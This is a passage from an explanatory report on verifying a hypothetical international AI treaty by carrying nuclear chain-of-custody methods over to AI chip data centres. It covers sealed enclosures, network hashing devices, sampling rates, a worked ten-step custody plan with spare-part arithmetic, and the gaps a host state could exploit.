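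A proper measure would have to include the chance of confirming a dishonest dismantlement. Suppose inspectors start out 90% sure that the host is honest, and would confirm 80% of honest dismantlements. If they would also confirm 10% of dishonest ones, a confirmation raises the 90% to about 99%, and a failure to confirm lowers it to 67%. But if they would confirm 60% of dishonest ones, a confirmation raises it only to 92%, and a failure to confirm lowers it only to 82%. The second inspection is hardly worth doing, but it might feel the same as the first to the inspectors.

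Nobody knows the real values, and the starting figure of 90% is a political judgement that governments would dispute. In practice, it might be enough for inspectors to list, for each way of diverting the material, which protections still worked during a break and how often each had failed in trials. At Jülich, this list would have shown that one camera was the only protection on an unsealed container for part of Thursday afternoon. The inspectors learned this only after the container had gone.

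## Which custody steps carry over to AI chips

An agreement on AI would concern AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run large models. The host would have to keep program code, training data and weights (the numbers that a model learns during training) secret. Anybody who copied the weights could run the model. Writers on AI verification usually call the host the "Prover" and the inspectors the "Verifier".

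### What inspectors would need to know

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility.

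Inspectors enforcing these rules would have to establish how many chips exist, where they are and what they compute. Custody helps most with location, because it can show that the chips inspectors counted in a hall last year are still there. But someone has to make an honest count first, and a chip that never left its rack may still have been used to train a forbidden model during that year.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task differently. The first part is checking that the host's declared computing was what the host claimed and met the rules. The second is checking for undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. They consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would not be checked.

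Chain of custody does not help inspectors find hidden data centres or undeclared warheads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on the chips, which inspectors could track from the factory, and relying less on searching for buildings. Few companies can make the chips, while developers may become able to spread one training run over many small data centres.

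An April 2026 review by Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical way to check them. It also found that international proposals were still only concepts or in early negotiation.

### Chips in sealed enclosures

The proposals differ in what they would put under joint custody. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could add up the chip's work and report only an agreed fact, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. It would therefore serve much the same purpose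 as an information barrier. If somebody broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret key that the processor uses to sign its reports, so nobody could use the device to produce convincing reports afterwards.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

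Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as a seal does, but does not have to keep a state's laboratories out completely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on the enclosures, suggests that tamper-evident enclosures could work where inspectors can visit the chips and nobody has to prevent misuse immediately. An enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of chips, a rack or something larger.

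As with stored plutonium, inspectors also have to check the seals soon enough to detect a violation before it is complete. If a host broke into the enclosures and finished a training run between yearly visits, the seals would prove the violation, but the model would already exist. The time between visits or remote checks would therefore need to be shorter than the shortest violation the parties care about.

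Building the monitoring into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use.

### Devices beside the chips

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer to leave the chips alone and install separate devices with one narrow job, such as recording what passes through the network. These devices could be much simpler than an AI chip, and the parties could make them together in an older type of factory or inspect them after manufacture. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work, but say the difficulty and cost of a full-scale network scheme are still unclear. "Several months" probably refers to a first device, and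 they expect a whole system to take a few years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a device in detail. It would sit where traffic enters and leaves a data centre. It would remove or randomise details of each data packet that a sender could use to hide a message, including its exact timing, and compute a hash of the packet's contents. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the host would store the contents. The inspectors could later challenge any hash and have the data behind it checked.

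No single processor in this design has to satisfy both sides. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, would let the host see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only the expected hashes, but the host could not interfere with what the inspectors receive. If the design works, it would avoid much of the dispute over who examines a device last.

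The designers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. But they assume that someone is physically monitoring the site so that no traffic can bypass the device, and leave that problem to others. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the computation.

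Other devices would measure the chips' electricity use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-activity data, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to disguise the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. A power trace is a little like a radiation template, since inspectors could compare it with the pattern expected from the declared work. But Harack and colleagues note that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak a chip's data even when the chip uses encryption, so the host would have to certify a power meter as carefully as a radiation detector.

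### A jointly guarded cluster

A record of what went in and out of a data centre is useful only if someone can check it against the declared work. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small clusters of chips that both sides have physically secured, where inspectors could have samples of the host's work rerun. Harack and colleagues would put such a cluster in a neutral country.

In their scheme, the host's data centre sends the inspectors hashes of its code, data and results as it works. The inspectors later choose some of these hashes, and the host encrypts the underlying files and sends them to the neutral building. A program that both sides have reviewed checks whether the files match the hashes and whether the work complied with the rules, and only its verdict leaves the building. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out without both sides' agreement, and each side might reserve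 the right to wipe the machines if it feared a seizure.

Sampling makes it practical to check the host's records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records.

Rerunning AI work does not always produce exactly the same result, so the inspectors might have to accept small differences, and a dishonest host could hide information in them. Harack and colleagues think construction of such a cluster could plausibly start at once, though they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

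The host would also be in a worse position than in the nuclear exercises, where the secret object stayed on its own site. Here it would send a copy of its model weights to a building it only partly controls. A state that considers its models vital to its security may refuse, even if the engineering is sound.

### Comparing chips with warheads

| Step | With warheads | With AI chips | Carries over? |
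|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides specify the measuring device | Practical for simple devices beside the chips, but much harder for the chips | Yes, for the devices |
| Random selection | Inspectors take apart some of a small batch | Batches are huge, but a sample cannot vouch for every advanced chip | With changes |
| Dual custody | Both sides watch one object for days | Both sides watch the factory, installation, repairs and any shared cluster | With changes |
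| Joint sealing | A container stays shut | The host must open racks for repairs, and can alter software without touching a seal | With changes |
| Sweeps | Detectors show that no fissile material is present | Chips emit no identifying radiation, and a hidden transmitter may be tiny | No |
| Hashes | Protect photographs and camera footage | Protect a continuous record of a data centre's traffic | Yes |
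| Rules for breaks | A break may leave a warhead unconfirmed for good | Parts fail often, and the host can replace a doubtful one | With changes |

The inspectors' greatest advantage with chips is that the initialisation problem nearly disappears. The features that identify a warhead are secret, but anyone allowed to buy an AI chip can run it, measure it and take it apart. To detect whether a host had put dummies in the racks and moved the real chips elsewhere, inspectors could pick a few at random, disconnect them from the network and give them a calculation that only the real chip could finish in time.

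Individual chips are harder to recognise because thousands of others are identical. Some chips contain a secret key that could identify them, but MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key despite current protections and use it to fake a chip's location. Harack and colleagues suggest that glitter and photographs might be good enough if inspectors update the register only during visits. The British team's improvised tag from 2009 may therefore be more useful than a more sophisticated one.

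The number of chips is a problem for any method that handles them one by one. Harack and colleagues cite a study that estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. At five minutes per seal, sealing 100,000 chips individually would take more than 8,000 hours, while sealing them in groups of 128 would take about 65 hours. Enclosures around racks or larger units therefore seem much more practical, especially for chips that the host will replace within a few years.

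### Joint design and random selection

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways for rival states to agree on a device. They could review an existing commercial design, but its makers will have planned for weaker attackers and rushed it to market. They could design a new one together and require each side to justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Or each bloc could supply its own processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

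Aarne and Petrie think software and processor designs are easier to check afterwards than physical enclosures, so the enclosures may need joint work most. Joint work can be slow, though. Work on the American–Russian measuring system AVNG lasted from the late 1990s to 2009, and AI developers would replace their chips several times in such a period.

Random selection works well with large batches, because the host loses little when inspectors take a few hundred chips out of 100,000. However, Harack and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to inspect an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors may therefore learn everything about the chips they cut up and still know little about the ones in use.

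How well sampling works depends on how many altered chips the host needs. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if the host had altered 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if it had altered one. Sampling therefore gives real protection against a forbidden training run, which would probably need many altered devices. It is nearly useless against smuggling out the weights of a powerful model, which might need only one.

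The inspectors can check the simple devices beside the chips more thoroughly than the chips themselves. Specialists can reliably image single-layer circuits made with older techniques, so a laboratory could compare the entire circuit of a sampled device with its design. There would also be far fewer of these devices than chips, so the inspectors could examine a larger share of them.

### Custody of equipment that never stops working

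A warhead in storage should do nothing, so its container can stay shut, but a chip has to run day and night, and the host will want to repair it, move it and update its software. Inspectors could not share custody of every chip the way the nuclear teams tried to share custody of a bag of seals.

The parties could share custody at the moments when tampering is easiest. Aarne and Petrie would keep a representative of each major bloc in the factories that make the guarantee processors, ship the finished devices in tamper-evident packaging and assign them to customers at random. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busy while a data centre is set up, then to return for hardware changes requested by the host, challenge inspections and random checks. Cameras and other sensors would monitor the data centre between visits.

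Arms control offers precedents for both resident inspectors and remote monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The paper also examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other directly. For AI, it recommends continuous monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong.

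Seals are less informative on a computer than on a container. An intact seal on a rack shows that nobody has opened it, but the host could still change what the equipment does by sending new software over the network. Some chips can already prove cryptographically which software they are running, but that proof depends on a secret key inside the hardware, which a seal can help protect. The parties would also need to decide in advance which updates the host may make without an inspector.

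Any device that the host and inspectors share needs particular care. At Jülich, the host plugged the inspectors' storage device into the terminal, and a data centre has thousands of places where the same mistake could happen.

### What replaces a sweep

A radiation sweep works because fissile material emits radiation that detectors can pick up. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are both rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips give off heat and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors might notice a large hidden cluster, but they cannot tell from across a room whether a chip is running a permitted calculation or a forbidden one. They also cannot easily show that a hall contains no concealed transmitter, and Harack and colleagues expect this to get harder as electronics shrink.

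The reasoning by elimination used in a sweep does carry over to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the host declares what its chips were doing, the inspectors confirm as much of the declaration as they can, and the two sides consider whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors confirm how 95% of the chip-hours were used. In a 30-day month, that leaves 360,000 of 7.2 million chip-hours unexplained. If each chip manages about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the host could have done 6.5 × 10²³ unexplained operations, about two-thirds of the limit in the MIRI draft. A second month like this would take it over the limit, so inspectors would have to add up unexplained time across months and data centres.

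Inspectors can record breaks in custody in the same account. If the cameras covering 500 chips fail for a day, inspectors can add 12,000 chip-hours, about 2% of the limit, to the unexplained total without deciding whether the failure was an accident. The nuclear exercises had no comparable way to measure a break, since a state has either dismantled a particular warhead or it has not.

This tolerance is essential because AI chips often break down, and the treaty would collapse within weeks if inspectors treated every chip that stopped responding as suspicious. If the inspectors doubt a chip or a monitoring device, the host can also scrap and replace it, which is impossible with the plutonium from a warhead.

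But the account covers only calculation. If somebody copies a model's weights during the gap, nothing goes missing, so no later count will reveal the copying. In a nuclear inspection, by contrast, a diverted component leaves either an empty container or a substitute that inspectors might detect. An agreement meant to stop dangerous models from spreading would therefore need stricter rules for breaks in custody than one that limited the size of training runs.

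### Hashes and what they leave out

Hashes carry over most easily. The NuDiVe inspectors copied them by hand, but a gateway would produce them automatically, and both sides could record when they received each one.

The limitation is also the same, since a matching hash does not show that a file is genuine or that no other files exist. In a data centre, the inspectors would therefore have to make sure that every cable leads through the gateway, which requires older custody methods: building plans, inspections, seals on cable ducts and somebody watching during repairs.

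The host also has a new duty to keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. If it loses some in an ordinary disk failure, it can't answer a challenge about that data and will look much like a host that has destroyed evidence. The rules for breaks should cover this, perhaps by letting the host report a loss before anyone asks about the missing files.

### The case for optimism

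Baker's 2023 paper made an early case for optimism. He reviewed how states had verified treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, although earlier, weaker systems had missed serious violations. He argued that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules through chips would be no worse than those states had already managed.

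He pointed out that states had accepted comparable intrusions. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. His rough calculations suggested that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less. He also observed that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so an incomplete system for AI would be worth building early.

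The comparison with nuclear treaties is more persuasive for counting chips than for checking what they compute. According to MIRI's summary, international inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, if states agreed to let them in. But the treaties in Baker's sample mostly counted missiles, tracked civilian material or detected explosions, so inspectors rarely needed to confirm a fact about the inside of a secret object. Verifying warhead dismantlement does require this, but no treaty yet includes such verification.

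Baker allowed for the difficulty by making his conclusion conditional on first developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data. Harack and colleagues think cryptography may make this easier than it was for warheads, because a host can now commit to a file without revealing it. They conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Two years after his first paper, Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, but still expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research had advanced substantially.

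### Objections to the comparison

The first of three objections from Andersson Sundén and colleagues is that a cluster of chips can train a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next. The nerve agent sarin, by contrast, has no civilian use, so inspectors who find it need not ask what it is for. Inspectors cannot tell from chain of custody whether a capability is dangerous. A limit on the number of operations gives them something to count instead, but somebody still has to show that the limit corresponds to the danger, and that relationship will keep changing as algorithms improve.

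Pay is another difficulty, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This probably matters less for custody than for other parts of verification, because checking seals, cables and serial numbers does not require machine learning expertise. An inspectorate would still need a few machine learning experts to design the tests and recognise a clever disguise.

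Their remaining objection, about speed, seems the most serious for joint design. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use protocols from 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A device designed around one generation of chips could be obsolete before both sides approved it. This favours devices that monitor the network connection, because nearly every data centre uses the same Ethernet standard, and a gateway could remain useful after the host replaced the chips behind it.

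Waiting for a perfect enclosure is also risky. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, and that this concentration may fade in about the time the research needs to finish. If so, states that waited could end up without a reliable count of the chips to enclose.

Neither side of this argument has much practical evidence. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed systems. These trials would be easier to organise than the nuclear exercises because they could use real chips and a model whose weights are already public. The organisers would not need a mock warhead or an invented country, and laws against spreading weapon designs would not limit what the inspectors could see. The organisers could also tell the host to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest offering large prizes to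 anybody who finds a flaw, which would be hard to imagine for a machine that measures warheads.

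## A worked custody plan for verification devices in a data centre

The organisers of such a pilot will have to decide which parts of a data centre to put under custody. In this invented example, a host declares a site with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. The servers are grouped into 50 pods of 2,000 chips. All traffic in or out of a pod passes through one verification device, which records a hash of it. Both states have to trust those 50 devices. Any figure here without a source is an assumption.

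The scale of this plan is realistic. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for sites of about 100,000 chips or more, and suggest perhaps one device per pod of thousands of chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya mentions that a stock exchange in Frankfurt used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Fifty devices therefore seems a manageable number to install, although the exchange did not have to worry about a hostile state. But Cankaya thinks that pods for running finished models could be as small as a few hundred chips. With 250 chips per pod, the same site would need 400 devices.

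| Quantity | Value in the example | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Verification devices | 50 | 60 at the Frankfurt exchange (Cankaya) |
| Time to read or fit a seal | 5 minutes | None from the warhead exercises |
| Chip failures | 48 a day | One per 50,000 chip-hours (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Device failures | 5% a year | None for these devices; the chip figure works out at 17.5% a year |
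| Camera interval | 30 seconds | One second to ten minutes or more (IAEA) |

### Sealing every server

The most obvious plan is to seal each of the 12,500 servers. At five minutes a seal, a two-person team would need about 1,040 hours, or half a working year, to read them all once. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, the agency verified just over 17,000 passive seals at nuclear facilities worldwide in 2021. Reading every seal at this site once would be nearly three-quarters of that number.

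Reading a random sample is much quicker. If the host has altered 1% of the servers, then by the sampling formula used earlier for batches of detectors, 295 readings, or about 25 hours of work, give a 95% chance of including at least one altered server. If the host has altered only one server, the inspectors would have to read 95% of all the servers for the same chance of including it, which would take about 990 hours.

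The right sample size depends on how many servers a violation needs. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as assumed in the earlier calculation of unexplained chip time, the 1,000 chips in 125 altered servers would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. Over a year, a host could reach it with only eight servers. Inspectors who came once a year would have to read about 3,900 seals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Monthly visits of about 380 readings each would take about the same time over the year and would reveal a violation much sooner.

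Repairs are a bigger problem than readings. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, this site would have 48 failures a day. If every failure meant opening a server, and the team spent five minutes checking the old seal and five fitting a new one, seal work would take eight hours a day. Some failures may need only a restart, but the host will also open servers for upgrades.

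*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) discusses a Swedish nuclear repository where casks would need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. It says that relying entirely on inspectors for this would be "an onerous burden" on the IAEA. By comparison, sealing every server would mean dozens of such operations a day at one site.

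### Guarding only the 50 devices

If the inspectors kept custody of only the verification devices, they would have 250 times fewer objects to track and could treat each one almost as carefully as a warhead container. But they would have to assume that every cable leaving a pod runs through its device, that no pod has a hidden transmitter or a spare connection to its neighbour, and that the servers are the ones the host declared. Harack and colleagues explicitly make the same assumptions, presuming that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously.

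Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of four things: the people who enter and what they touch, the devices' cabling, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. The radio and sound sensors would send inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts only occasionally, at random. Continuous monitoring would therefore protect the servers in place of seals.

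The procedure below assumes that two inspectors live near the site.

1. Joint specification. Engineers from both states write the design, and each state keeps a copy of the drawings, software and test results. They choose the seals and seal readers in the same way, and each side attends the other's tests. PNNL, an American national laboratory, once tested seals for Russia's Mayak store in the United States alone, and Russian organisations would have had to accept the results before anybody used them. Here both states test the seals in the heat and airflow of a working data centre. Any component that one side cannot explain to the other counts as a break, and the design goes no further until they have replaced it.

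2. Batch delivery. A factory builds 112 identical devices: 50 for use, six spares and 56 for laboratories. The host receives them outside the secure area, and the inspectors count them and check the serial numbers against the factory's list. Neither side has to guard the batch before the draw. A missing or extra device sends the whole batch back.

3. Random draw. Each side chooses a secret number and gives the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to put the devices in random order. Cankaya and colleagues use a similar exchange to generate random numbers that neither side controls. Both teams sign the resulting list. If a number does not match its hash, or somebody has moved a device during the draw, the teams start again.

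4. Destructive examination. Each side takes 28 devices to its own laboratory and compares the circuits and software with the drawings. The other 56 wait in a cabinet under joint seal, with a camera on it. The laboratories exchange their reports on an agreed day, so neither can adjust its findings to the other's. An unexplained difference in any device stops the installation.

5. Dual custody to the rack. A host technician carries each device in a case that both sides have closed with their own marks, and an inspector walks alongside. The marks matter because the British and Norwegian teams lost sight of their seals on a much shorter errand. The teams photograph the marks when they leave the cabinet and again at the rack. If the pictures differ, the device goes to a laboratory and the next on the list takes its place.

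6. Joint sealing. The technician connects the device, closes its enclosure and fits two seals of different types, one electronic and one adhesive. An inspector adds reflective particles to the adhesive seal, and the host adds its own mark. With the IAEA's newer etched seals, according to Nuclear Engineering International, an inspector enters the location and takes three reference photographs, and the same record would serve here. Both sides keep the photographs and their hashes. A seal that fails to close, or a blurred photograph, is only a break if somebody leaves before the teams have put it right.

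7. Camera cover. Two cameras watch each device and each other, and one person from each side watches the pictures live. A picture every ten minutes might miss a five-minute swap, so these cameras take one every 30 seconds. The host stores the pictures and gives the inspectors a hash every hour. If both cameras lose sight of a device, the inspectors read its seals within the hour. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes going further and combining tamper-evident cameras with the chips' own cryptographic proof of what they are running.

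8. Periodic reading. Every week the two inspectors read all 100 seals with a host escort, which takes them just over eight hours. They photograph each adhesive seal and save the log of each electronic one. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a video inspection costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, possibly with AI-generated pictures. Video is therefore a supplement here. If a seal doesn't match its record, the host unplugs the pod's link, and the inspectors add the pod's work since the last good reading to the unexplained total.

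9. Replacement. When a device fails, the host unplugs the pod's link and tells the inspectors, who read the old seals before anybody opens the enclosure. The inspectors cut the seals, and the technician installs a spare and fits new ones. This follows the IAEA's practice of letting an operator apply seals or remove them, but not both. The teams record the serial numbers and times and keep the failed device for joint examination. Opening the enclosure before the inspectors have read the seals is a break.

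10. Removal. At the end of a device's life, the inspectors read and cut its seals while the host watches. The host then destroys the memory in front of them, because it may still hold private traffic, and the two sides examine what is left against the drawings. They strike the device off the register. If it has left the rack before the inspectors have read its seals, its records since the last reading are in doubt.

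### How much the draw protects

Because there are few devices, altering one could leave 2,000 chips unmonitored. At the assumed speed, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days, so the inspectors read the seals weekly. One altered device is enough for a forbidden training run here, which undermines the argument that such a run would need many altered devices and so would probably show up in a sample.

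The two sides together destroy half the batch, but an inspecting state that trusted only its own laboratory would have a 25% chance of catching a single altered device, or a 77% chance of catching at least one if five were altered. If it also trusted the host's laboratory, the chances would be 50% and 97%, but a host that had altered the devices would be unlikely to report it.

The cost of destroying so many devices is probably affordable. Cankaya expects verification to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips at this site are worth roughly $3.1 billion, and 1% of that is $31 million. That would pay for all 112 devices at about $280,000 each, with nothing left for cameras and staff.

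Cankaya's answer is the principle behind the gateway design, which needs no jointly trusted processor. Each state would supply its own processors, made in separate supply chains, and the processors would check one another's hashes. Only the optical parts would need joint inspection, and either side could remove one at short notice and send it to a laboratory. That seems better than 50 identical boxes, because an altered processor's hashes would not match the others'. The custody steps would stay much the same, but the draw and the destructive examination would focus on the optical parts.

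Ansari describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring. Its designers consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, which is a reason for caution about any custody plan this elaborate.

### How many spares

With 50 devices and a 5% yearly failure rate, the site should expect an average of 2.5 failures a year. If the failures are independent, the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!. The chance of six or fewer failures is 98.6%, so six spares would be too few in about one year in 70. Five would be enough in 95.8% of years.

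The result depends heavily on the failure rate, which nobody can know before such devices have been in service. If the devices failed as often as AI chips do, the site would have about nine failures a year on average and would need 16 spares for a 99% chance of having enough. With 400 devices and the original 5% failure rate, it would average 20 failures a year, and 30 spares would be enough in about 98.7% of years.

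Routine testing uses up spares too. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to regularly examine a random sample of the devices' enclosures. If inspectors took two installed devices a year to a laboratory, the site would need eight spares instead of six.

A faulty component could also make many devices fail in the same month, whereas the Poisson calculation assumes that failures are independent. A replacement batch might take months to arrive because it needs its own draw and laboratory examination. The parties would be wise to keep a few more spares than the formula gives.

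### A reader that fails during a replacement

Suppose a device fails at 2 a.m. The host unplugs the pod's link and calls the inspectors, who read the old seals, find them intact and cut them. The technician installs a spare device and fits new seals. The inspectors' reader then shuts down before confirming that the electronic seal is closed. Something similar happened to the seal laptop at Jülich in 2022.

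If the inspectors have brought a second reader that both sides approved along with the first, they confirm the seal within minutes. The pod has been offline for about three hours. If the host left the chips running, the inspectors add 6,000 chip-hours to the unexplained total, about 1% of the 10²⁴ limit.

Without an approved spare, the teams could leave the link unplugged and guard the enclosure together until an approved reader arrives from another site, perhaps two days later. This preserves custody, but the host loses the use of a pod during that time. If the host keeps the chips running without a link, their 96,000 chip-hours add about 17% of the limit to the unexplained total, so six such incidents would exceed the limit.

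The inspectors could not rely on a laptop lent by the host to read the electronic seal, even though borrowing one would get the pod running again before breakfast. If they used it and nobody objected until the next weekly reading, a week of the pod's work would be in doubt.

| | Approved spare reader | No spare, both sides wait | No spare, borrowed laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod offline | 3 hours | 2 days | 4 hours |
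| Unexplained chip-hours | 6,000 | 96,000, or none if the chips are off | Up to 336,000 |
| Share of the 10²⁴ limit | 1% | 17%, or none | Up to 60% |
| Custody | Intact | Intact | Broken until an approved reader checks a new seal |

The inspectors must also be able to get at a spare reader if the first one fails. They should carry two readers to every replacement and keep any others behind an adhesive seal, which they can check with a camera. If the spares were in a cabinet closed only by an electronic seal, the inspectors would need a working reader to check the seal.

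The teams would still have to work out whether the broken reader wore out or one side caused the fault. Cankaya points out that a deliberate device failure can leak one bit of information, and suggests that the parties agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. For example, they might allow two reader failures a year and examine the third together in a laboratory.

### What the inspectors would still miss

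The inspectors could follow all ten steps perfectly and still miss a connection that bypasses the devices. Cankaya and colleagues list radio, power lines and heat as ways a host might get signals out of a building it controls. The devices also would not reveal a forbidden model that the host trained and used entirely inside the site.

The largest gap that Cankaya and colleagues found is in the permitted traffic, where a host could hide information in the small differences that inspectors have to tolerate when they rerun its work. They estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second for 200,000 chips. At half that rate, a site of 100,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than five days, even with 100 seals intact. The best remedy is to make reruns exactly reproducible, which recent work suggests is possible. A host that pretended its hardware had failed could leak less than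 a thousand bits a day that way.

Traffic into the site is hashed but otherwise unrestricted, so the host could send hidden instructions to its own chips. The laboratories would also miss a mistake in the joint design.

A host could also build a replica of the whole arrangement and practise on it in secret before its first attempt on the real site. Cankaya acknowledges this but thinks the host would still find it hard to succeed, because each attempt would have to get past every layer at once. This depends on the layers being separate. If the same guards look after the cameras, the cabling and the cabinet of spares, a host that bribed them would face fewer layers than the plan appears to have.
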